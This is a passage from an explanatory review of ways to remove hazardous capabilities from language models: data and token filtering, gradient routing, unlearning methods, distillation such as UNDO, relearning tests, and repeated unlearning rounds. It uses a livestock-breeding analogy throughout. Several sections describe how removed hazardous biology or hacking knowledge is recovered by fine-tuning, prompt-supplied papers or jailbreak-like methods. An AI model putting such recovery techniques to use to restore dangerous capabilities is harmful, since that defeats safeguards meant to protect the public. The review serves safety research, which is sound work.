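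The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers used two harder versions of the test. In the first, the model never sees the four options together, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The second keeps the multiple-choice format but drops questions that models can answer from the options alone. On this version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered models.

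Filtering had a much larger advantage under further training. The researchers trained the models on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two powerful processors. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had no hazardous knowledge to uncover.

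### Filtering single tokens

A document filter causes a form of linkage drag, because it discards harmless sentences along with the harmful ones beside them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this loss by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

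They began by labelling a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They identified 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases like "insert the catheter".

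Labelling all the training text this way would have cost too much, so they used the sample to train a small classifier. It reads the text on both sides of a token, since only context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. They ran this classifier over the pretraining text and dealt with the flagged tokens in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves a flagged token in the text but gives the model no training in predicting it. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token *i*, the model trains on

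$$L = \sum_i m_i\,\ell_i$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens, which help it make sense of the rest of the sentence, and it may learn something from them. Token removal masks the loss too, but also puts a blank placeholder where each flagged token was.

In models with 521 million weights, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss in medicine. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly below the unfiltered model on biology. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

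Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical papers until these models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one. They did the same with a model that had lost its medical knowledge through RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

| Method, in the model with 1.8 billion weights | Medical text needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
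| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Document filtering looks much weaker in Rathi and Radford's study than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because their filter was less strict. O'Brien and colleagues discarded anything suspicious, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed medical text against harmless text wrongly removed. Rathi and Radford also asked a different question, how much training a filtered model needs to catch up completely, and medicine is a far larger subject than hazardous biology. So how well a filtered model resists retraining seems to depend heavily on how much the filter lets through.

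Larger models needed less medical text to catch up, relative to the computation spent on pretraining, whichever method the researchers had used. RMU weakened fastest as models grew, so the advantage of filtering increased, but these results don't establish how long a filtered model with hundreds of billions of weights would withstand training on such text.

### When the filter makes mistakes

While working on GPT-2, Radford had seen how little text a model needs to learn something. The model's training documents were in English, but some contained a few words of French, and GPT-2 picked up basic French from them. A model could likewise learn hazardous knowledge from small amounts of text in documents that pass a filter.

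The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability *a* and the researchers flip a share *r* of its labels, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

When *a* is 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective.

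A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it flags anything that might be medical. This removes nearly all the medical text, but also a good deal of useful text. A large enough model can learn the useful subjects from what is left, and Rathi and Radford found that stricter filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medicine and keeping other subjects as models grew. But it also made the models somewhat worse at everything, which would make them weaker parents.

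Better labels would not remove every error, because the classifier detects text about medicine, whereas the developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. A passage on statistics might improve a model's medical ability without mentioning a disease.

### Training the capability into a removable part

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to handle labelling errors better. The developer keeps the harmful text in the training data but, before pretraining, reserves a small share of the weights for the harmful subject. Text labelled as harmful changes only those weights, and the developer erases them after training.

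The hope is that this also works for harmful text that the labels missed. Once the reserved weights handle most of the subject, the model may use them for unlabelled passages too, and most of what it learns from those passages would then end up in the reserved weights. With filtering, any harmful text that the filter misses can change any weight in the model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents an improved version called selective gradient masking and compares it with two document filters. The weaker filter removed only articles classified as biology, while the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given loss on general text, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The result was the same when the researchers compared models by their knowledge of subjects close to biology instead of general text.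 The method also tolerated wrong labels well in an experiment that removed one language from a model trained on simple stories in two languages.

Gradient routing partly answers the sceptics who say that useful and harmful capabilities share weights. LOCUS and similar methods look for a capability after ordinary training has spread it through the model, whereas gradient routing influences where it goes during training. To do the same, a breeder would have to put an unwanted gene on its own chromosome, which could then be dropped without losing anything else. The developer also gets two models from one training run, since approved users can have the version that keeps the reserved weights. However, knowledge that harmful and useful capabilities both need, such as how proteins work, has to be outside the reserved weights if the reduced model is to keep it.

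*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), from October, applies the idea to models that have already been through pretraining. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The developer assigns some experts to the hazardous subject, then trains the model on both hazardous and general text. The weights that change depend on the text:

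$$\text{weights updated} = \begin{cases} \text{hazard experts and routers} & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \text{original experts and routers} & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

The method also keeps the routers from sending general text to the hazard experts, so the original experts learn to process it without them. The original experts' hazardous knowledge should then decay because nothing in this training maintains it, and the developer can delete the hazard experts.

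This would spare the developer a new pretraining run, but the resulting model may still contain hazardous knowledge. The method freezes all the components that every token passes through, including the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. Any hazardous knowledge already stored in those components therefore remains.

### The cost of a clean parent

Filtering data costs much less than pretraining a model. A developer who is about to pretrain a new model anyway pays extra only for the filtering, while one who wants to fix a finished model has to repeat the most expensive stage of its training. Training a fresh network to imitate an unlearned model is another way to start over, but it also requires a substantial training run.

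A developer who follows Li and colleagues' proposal also needs a second model, with the missing knowledge, for approved users. Rathi and Radford suggest making the filtered model first and then training the removed material back into a copy. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early, which should make this reasonably efficient for the developer, and they expect it to remain expensive for an attacker. But this only protects against attackers with fewer resources than the developer, and a government that obtained the weights could presumably afford the same training.

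O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper option for models that the developer serves online. Approved users would get the filtered model with a database of the hazardous material, which the model could consult when answering them.

### Material supplied in the prompt

That proposal works because a filtered model can use information it did not see in training, and an attacker can exploit the same ability. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered them well.

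Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, even when the answer was in the prompt. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so for a long project in which an AI agent finds dozens of papers and works out how to combine them, because the model then contributes skill as well as facts.

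A model ignorant of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, depending on how its training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think that a token-filtered model can easily tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which is all this kind of refusal requires. But the token-filtered model was worse than the unfiltered model at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily make it refuse questions about infectious disease and answer those about neurology.

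### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material on hacking from its training data. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started from weights that already had some hacking ability and was not a clean parent in the sense of these experiments.

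Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as its later training grew, although nobody was trying to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

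Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
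|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts and 47.7 with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. They look somewhat better measured by the failure rate, which they doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model is still good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks built for testing attacks.

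Moonshot had the limited goal of not releasing an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any existing model, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Its model could meet that goal and still be dangerous.

The drop was probably small because hacking depends heavily on general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, write a test, and try again when the test doesn't work. Ordinary programming tasks train all of these skills. But Kimi K3 may also have picked up a lot of security knowledge in pretraining that it could not yet use well, and the new training may have made that knowledge usable. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer could test them by filtering out security material from the start of pretraining and then giving the model the same programming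 practice.

The International AI Safety Report says that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The experiments on biology and medicine removed large bodies of fact, and a model that was never trained on which mutation makes a virus spread more easily can't readily work it out. Writing an exploit is more like a particular use of programming. If general programming practice is enough to produce that skill, then hacking and programming are as hard to separate in the training data as in the weights. A developer could then get a recurrent parent that can't hack only by training a model that programs badly, and few users would want backcrossing to restore that model's other traits.

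## Is the capability gone or only unexpressed?

When a developer tries to remove a capability from a finished model instead of filtering its training data, a low test score may mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it but no longer shows it. Breeders have the same difficulty with carriers, which have a recessive allele for a trait but don't show the trait themselves.

### How long a hidden allele lasts

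Suppose breeders cull every animal with two copies of a harmful recessive allele but cannot recognise carriers. Let *q* be the allele's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of the gene in the population, and let *p* be 1 − *q*. If animals mate at random, the newborns are AA, Aa and aa in the proportions *p*², 2*pq* and *q*². Once the aa animals have gone, the frequency among the remaining parents is

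$$q' = \frac{pq}{p^2 + 2pq} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

Turning both sides upside down gives 1/*q*′ = 1/*q* + 1. So 1/*q* grows by exactly one in each generation, and after *t* generations

$$q_t = \frac{q_0}{1 + t\,q_0}$$

Reducing the frequency from 1% to 0.1% takes 900 generations, because 1/*q* has to rise from 100 to 1,000. *Changes in disease gene frequency over time with differential genotypic fitness* (Thompson, Heesterbeek and van Arendonk, 2006) reports the same figure from a spreadsheet model, but prints the formula with a minus sign, which would make the allele more common over time. Carvajal-Rodriguez (2023) gives the correct formula in *1LocusSim*, a teaching simulator.

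Culling affected animals removes a rare recessive allele slowly because carriers have nearly all the copies. When the allele's frequency is 1%, only 1% of its copies are in affected animals, so culling those animals leaves the other 99% in place. The share in affected animals shrinks further as the allele becomes rarer.

Crossing to a clean line is much faster, taking four generations rather than 900. If one parent of every calf has no copy of the allele, the allele's frequency halves each generation, from 1% to about 0.06% after four. The Danish teaching page *Selection against the recessive* explains that dairy breeders can get this effect by testing only the bulls. In 1992, the allele for BLAD, an inherited immune deficiency, made up about 15% of the copies of its gene in Danish cows. By 2000, testing all new bulls had reduced this to below 7%.

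Thompson and colleagues modelled a population of 1,200 breeding bulls and 15,000 cows in which 1% were carriers. Testing the bulls brought the share of carriers below 0.1% in four generations, and breeders had to cull only 23 of the 4,823 bulls tested. Hjortø, Henryon and colleagues (2021) simulated a lethal allele in *Pre-selection against a lethal recessive allele in breeding schemes*. The allele took ten generations to fall from about 5% to 2.5% when breeders ignored carriers, but it was gone by the second generation when they culled every carrier.

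A hidden allele can also spread widely before anyone notices it. According to Mississippi State University Extension's *Managing Genetic Defects in Beef Cattle Herds*, a carrier bull used for artificial insemination may sire several thousand calves before the defect appears. Cole (2015) writes in *A simple strategy for managing many recessive disorders* that breeders identified most such mutations only after the bull had many daughters and its sons were also in use. Similarly, thousands of copies of an open-weight model could be in use before anyone discovers that the supposedly removed capability is still there.

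The numbers do not carry over to AI, because a single model has no allele frequency, but the reason for the slow progress does. A developer who trains away each harmful answer that testers find can correct only the behavior the model shows.

### The test cross

To find out whether a healthy bull was a carrier, breeders used to mate it with affected cows. An affected cow (aa) always passes on *a*, so each calf of a carrier bull has an even chance of being affected. The bull escapes detection only if every calf happens to be normal. The probability of that after *n* calves is

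$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is about 0.8% when *n* is 7. The farming publication Ag Proud illustrates this with coat colour, since red is recessive to black in cattle. Seven matings with red cows give 99% confidence that a black bull does not carry the red allele.

With black cows chosen at random, the same confidence takes more than 367 matings. That figure fits a herd in which about 5% of the cows are carriers, because a carrier bull would then produce a red calf in only about 1 mating in 80. A calf shows the bull's hidden red allele only if it inherits a second copy from its mother, which a red cow always supplies and most black cows cannot.

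### The relearning test

The relearning test corresponds to the matings with red cows. The tester briefly trains a copy of the unlearned model on the removed subject and measures how much of the capability returns. Asking ordinary questions is more like mating with random black cows, because hidden knowledge may seldom affect the answers.

The analogy no longer holds once the trait has been removed. Barring a new mutation, a bull without the red allele never sires a red calf, even with red cows, whereas any capable model can learn virology if someone trains it on enough virology. The relevant measure is therefore how quickly the capability returns, compared with how quickly a filtered model learns it from the same training.

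The filtered model also controls for related knowledge. A model trained on Python will learn Perl quickly even if its training data contained no Perl, so fast learning alone does not prove that Perl was hidden in the weights. The filtered model was trained on Python too, so Python cannot explain any extra speed in the unlearned model.

A model that fails a relearning test still has the capability, but passing shows only that the training the tester used didn't reveal it. Longer or better-chosen training might have, and nobody can calculate the chance of that, whereas breeders can calculate the chance that a carrier passes a test cross.

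In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a clearer test. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the exact years of different events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. Retraining could get the model to try to answer again but could not teach it the held-back facts, so if its score on those facts rose, it must have known them all along. After retraining, none of the unlearning methods they tried came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-back facts.

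Deeb and Roger later got a different result on one of their four data sets, which consisted of random birthdays they had taught the model by fine-tuning. After correcting an error in the data, they could no longer recover the birthdays, and unlearning seemed to have removed them. The original finding held for the other three data sets, which tested knowledge from pretraining. This is evidence from only one data set, but facts that a model learned late may be easier to remove. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so experiments on facts added afterwards could make unlearning look more effective than it is.

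Their design does not work for skills. Training on some Perl problems improves performance on the rest, so the tester can't hold any back as independent evidence. Testing for a skill still requires the comparison with a filtered model.

Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year by trying many ways of recovering removed knowledge. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) reports that they recovered hazardous capabilities from models treated with RMU, partly by methods that resemble jailbreaks. Hidden knowledge can therefore matter even in a closed model that users cannot retrain. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites the same work among studies in which a little fine-tuning reversed unlearning, even when the new text had little to do with the removed subject. Such text could hardly have retaught the subject, so the knowledge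 was probably still there.

### Newer tests

By 2025 evaluators were making wider use of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations as well as its prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argued that tampering makes capability evaluations more rigorous. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to further training as the main criterion in recent studies of robust unlearning.

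Most methods still do poorly by that criterion, including some that look excellent before retraining. The method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting a set of invented authors while keeping other abilities, and the next best scored 0.83. Both did worse after the researchers retrained the models on the removed material.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) also used invented authors, and its comparison included a model that had not been trained on the authors in question. The table shows results for the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. The first three columns of figures show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how readily the model completes the removed answers.

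| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on retain examples | After retraining on retain and forget examples | Useful ability before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the removed authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.384 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

Before retraining, the RMU model looked slightly cleaner than the model that had never been trained on the authors and was just as useful, so a developer judging by these two scores would have preferred it. The same retraining then brought the RMU model to 0.755 and the other model to 0.082. Since the other model learned so little from retraining, most of what the RMU model recovered must already have been in its weights.

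The researchers found a similar pattern with hacking knowledge, which their larger model had learned in pretraining. RMU lowered that model's WMDP score from 58.3% to 47.9%. Retraining on harmless retain examples alone raised it to 55.2%, which recovered about 70% of the loss.

Forget-Retain Pruning, the researchers' own method, sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It was more durable because retraining on general text barely changes weights that only the removed subject uses. In training, the change to a weight depends partly on how strongly the current text activates the input to that weight. However, the method reduced the larger model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, a large loss for a drop of about 15 points in hacking knowledge.

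Other recent comparisons lack a clean model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* ranks LOCUS above gradient ascent after retraining, but without a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on filtered data, we can't tell how much of either model's recovery came from hidden knowledge. Models that start from different scores are also hard to compare. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore pairs models that had forgotten equally well before retraining and tests them on held-back questions. Its addition to an existing method consistently reduced recovery.

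The best result comes from a model that handles images as well as text. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), researchers removed visual knowledge and then retrained the model on 20% of the forgotten images. Its accuracy on questions about them rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Recovery increased with the amount of retraining data, so retraining on more images might have restored more of the knowledge.

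### Matching a clean model's behaviour

Lee and colleagues tested whether a capability is gone when unlearning succeeds completely by the usual standard, meaning that the unlearned model gives the same outputs as a filtered one.

The researchers set up two small cases. In the first, a model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean, and the aim was to remove Korean. In the second, a model with 300 million weights learned arithmetic, and the aim was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In each case they also trained a model on data with the unwanted material filtered out.

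They then trained two "students" to imitate the filtered model's predictions on both wanted and unwanted text. One student started as the original model, with all its capabilities. The other started with random weights. The training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another:

$$D = \sum_x \pi_f(x)\,\log\frac{\pi_f(x)}{\pi_s(x)}$$

Here $\pi_f(x)$ and $\pi_s(x)$ are the probabilities that the filtered model and the student give to *x* as the next token. The divergence is zero only when the predictions are identical. It fell almost to zero for both students, so they behaved almost exactly like the filtered model and like each other.

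The researchers then retrained all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They repeated this with different settings and recorded the fastest recovery. The student that had started as the original model regained the capability quickly. The student that had started with random weights took about as long as the filtered model.

The first student is the AI equivalent of a carrier. It still had much of what the original model had learned, but no test of its ordinary behaviour would have distinguished it from a clean model. Imprecise unlearning cannot explain the failure, because the student had a perfect example to imitate and copied it almost perfectly.

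Some current methods work similarly. DUET trains a model to imitate the outputs it gives when a prompt tells it to act as though it had never heard of the subject. Zhong and colleagues report that the trained model resists attempts to recover the knowledge through prompts. Given Lee and colleagues' result, retraining is likely to be harder to resist, because the trained model starts from the original weights.

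### Distillation and UNDO

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. A developer with a finished model usually has no filtered model to use as the teacher, so Lee and colleagues tried unlearned models instead. They made these with RMU, with gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, and with MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on forget-set text. They then distilled each one into a student that started with random weights.

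The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. The teachers probably still had the capability in their weights, but the students learned only from outputs that did not show it.

A worse teacher produced a student that was less resistant to relearning. In the arithmetic case, the RMU teacher got 62% of the wanted problems right and 6.8% of the unwanted ones, while the MaxEnt teacher got 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was still more resistant to relearning than the RMU teacher itself.

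Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It starts the student somewhere between the unlearned model and random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is a set of random weights like those at the start of pretraining, β controls the size of this noise, and α controls how much of the unlearned model the mixture replaces. When α is 0, the student is the unlearned model. When α and β are both 1, the student is completely random. The researchers then distil the unlearned model into the student until the student reaches at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or until they have used all the training data once. β mattered less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding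 noise also worked.

They placed the results on a scale:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

*P* is each model's performance on the removed capability after relearning. *R* is 0 if UNDO is no more robust than unlearning alone and 1 if it is as robust as filtering. Both *R* and the compute needed for repair increased with α. The removal of Korean became noticeably more durable at an α of only 0.2, but the removal of multiplication and division needed about 0.55 or more.

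At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training a new model on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires sorting all of it. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They could apply unlearning to the large model first and get much of this benefit with little extra computation.

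UNDO did less well on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, setting α to 0.25 and adding no noise. It made both RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning, but the models lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU. Rival methods offered a similar balance between durable removal and useful ability. Lee and colleagues could not damage the model more because it could not recover.

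| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (chance) |

The researchers attribute this to too little training. They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used to pretrain it. In the small experiments, repair with α at 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same proportions for Gemma 2 would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. Their explanation is plausible, but the strong results so far come only from very small models with artificial tasks.

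### Selecting on behaviour alone

UNDO deliberately damages the original weights and rebuilds the useful behaviour from model outputs, while a backcross to the original model restores as many original weights as it can without failing the test for the harmful capability. If that test measures only behaviour, the developer will approve carriers, which are models that keep the capability without expressing it. Choosing the approved candidate closest to the original makes the problem worse, because it favours the smallest change that hides the capability.

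Selecting for useful ability could also help the hidden capability survive. Thompson and colleagues modelled a lethal recessive allele that gave carriers a 10% advantage in breeding, and its frequency settled at 8.3% instead of falling to zero. In a real example, Brown Swiss cows that carry the allele for weaver, a fatal nervous disease, give more milk. Hidden knowledge of dangerous viruses might likewise improve a model's answers to ordinary biology questions. If so, a developer who chose the candidate with the best biology score among those that passed the WMDP test would tend to choose one with the most hidden knowledge. No experiment appears to have tested this.

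Cattle breeders largely solved their version of the problem with DNA tests, which read the allele directly and have replaced test matings. Developers have no equally reliable way to read a capability from a model's weights. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues propose a rough substitute that requires no retraining. Let *D* be the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, *F* the importance of each weight for the forget set relative to the retain set, and *R* the reverse. Their score is

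$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights, so a high score means that unlearning mainly changed weights specific to the removed subject. Across 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that relearning brought back, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Restoring original weights therefore need not make a removal fragile, provided that the developer leaves the weights specific to the removed subject changed. But the score mostly separates pruning from ordinary training methods, and is little help in identifying the best of the ordinary methods.

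For now, the developer would have to run a relearning test in every round, on a copy of each serious candidate, and discard the copy afterwards. Plant breeders do similar extra work when they self-pollinate plants to expose a recessive allele. Holding back some facts would make the test easier to interpret when the capability is a body of knowledge, but testing for a skill such as hacking would still require a filtered model for comparison.

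A single relearning test would not be enough. In their WMDP experiments, Lee and colleagues found that existing methods could withstand some kinds of retraining but fail against others. RepNoise, for example, resisted one kind less well than it resisted most others. Question format matters too. Proud and Fram found that edited models recognised answers they no longer gave. A developer who used the same test in every round could select models that pass only that test, so the developer should reserve some kinds of retraining and some question formats for testing the final candidate.

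## Do repeated rounds refine the model or wear it down?

Testing a model in every round is worthwhile only if the rounds improve it. Repeated crosses improve barley because each cross to Manchuria replaces more donor genes and leaves the earlier replacements alone. A second round of unlearning may not help a model, because it may change many of the same weights as the first, and can add to the damage or undo some of the removal. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) suggests that repeated unlearning might balance several aims better than a single attempt, but that performance can also deteriorate over the rounds until the model becomes unstable and loses valuable knowledge.

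The effect of repeated rounds depends largely on which model each round starts from. The developer can edit the model produced by the previous round, or make each edit to the original model separately and merge the edits afterwards. The developer can also alternate removal with ordinary training, so that useful abilities can recover before the next removal.

### Continuing from the last edited model

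Most experiments of this kind imitate a company that receives one deletion request after another. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Their models had to forget four authors in each of five rounds.

They describe two ways the damage grows. Accumulative decline is the sum of the damage from each round. Cascading degradation comes from interaction between rounds. Forgetting one group of authors also weakens the model's memory of similar authors scheduled for later rounds. In those rounds, the developer applies full-strength unlearning to material the model has already half forgotten, and overshoots.

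Gradient ascent makes this worse because it speeds up as it succeeds. Suppose a model gives an answer with probability π = σ(*z*), where σ is the logistic function and *z* is a score that training can change. The strength of the push on *z* is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log \pi = 1 - \pi$$

If π is 0.9, the push is 0.1, but if earlier rounds have lowered π to 0.5, the push is 0.5, five times as strong. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a related result for a simple logistic model with two similar sets of data. Unlearning the second set moves the weights further if the model has already unlearned the first, and the extra movement grows with the number of training steps.

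They also tested this directly by comparing successive unlearning with independent unlearning, which starts a separate run from the original weights for each group of authors. For the same amount of forgetting, successive unlearning reduced the model's general ability more, and the loss per round kept growing.

The table shows the general ability of Phi-1.5, a small model, on a scale from 0 to 1. NPO (negative preference optimization) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as training goes on. ALKN is the researchers' own method.

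| After round | NPO with training on retain examples | ALKN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.453 |

The fifth round of NPO damaged the model three times as much as the first, while the fifth round of ALKN did almost no damage. The two methods removed the model's knowledge of the authors about equally well. ALKN subtracts a task vector in each round, but it sets a weaker training target for material the model has partly forgotten. It also steers each round towards different weights and slows changes to weights that earlier rounds altered.

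In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran up to 300 removal requests, where earlier studies had typically run fewer than ten. A single removal by gradient ascent barely affected Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, but when requests arrived one at a time, the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell sharply within 25 requests. The researchers attribute the drop to overlapping requests that repeatedly suppress the same common words, a fixed algorithm that keeps pushing in the same direction, and weights that drift further and further from their original values.

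The FIT method skips text that resembles earlier requests unless it still contributes something distinct. It uses a gentler algorithm for requests the model is more sensitive to, and it changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. The score for useful ability measures how closely it matches that of a model trained only on the retain examples, with 1 as a perfect match. FIT scored 0.88 after 60 requests and 0.71 after 120, then stayed between 0.70 and 0.72 up to 300.

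More rounds did not always do more damage. Gradient ascent combined with training on retain examples scored 0.01 after 60 requests but 0.48 after 300, so the later rounds apparently restored some of what the earlier ones had destroyed. On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the same method's score fell from 0.85 to 0.44.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports a counterexample in an image classifier that recognised 100 classes. Each of ten rounds removed one class, and accuracy on the remaining classes stayed high and stable. But image classes have separate labels, which probably makes them easier to remove cleanly than knowledge spread through a language model.

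### Protecting earlier removals

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, offer a repair that developers can add to most existing unlearning methods. After each round, they record the main directions of the activations that the forgotten material produces in each layer. If the columns of *V* are these directions and *G* is a layer's gradient in a later round, they replace *G* with

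$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

For any input *x* that lies along the recorded directions, $\tilde{G}x = 0$, so the new step does not change how the layer responds to it. LOCUS uses a similar projection to choose what to erase. Here, the projection stops later rounds from altering what earlier rounds erased. Further erasure would needlessly reduce useful ability, and training on retain examples might bring the erased material back.

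The researchers tested the projection with four unlearning methods on TOFU, using a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.599 for general ability.

| Method | After five rounds | After five rounds with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| Training the model to say it doesn't know | 0.037 | 0.465 |

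After the first round, every method but the last scored about the same with the projection as without it, and the last scored lower with it. The projection helped in later rounds, which is consistent with it preventing damage from building up.

Each round can protect up to 256 more directions per layer, which leaves less room for later changes. A layer with 2,048 inputs could have no unprotected directions left after eight rounds. Belieni and colleagues tested only five rounds, on models of up to 3 billion weights, and did not test relearning.

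Their results also cast doubt on how far these findings generalise. They found that ALKN's general ability fell to 0.004 after five rounds, whereas Wuerkaixi and colleagues had measured 0.453. Xu and colleagues found that ALKN still scored 0.62 on their own scale after 300 requests. The three teams used different models, requests and settings.

### Starting every edit from the original

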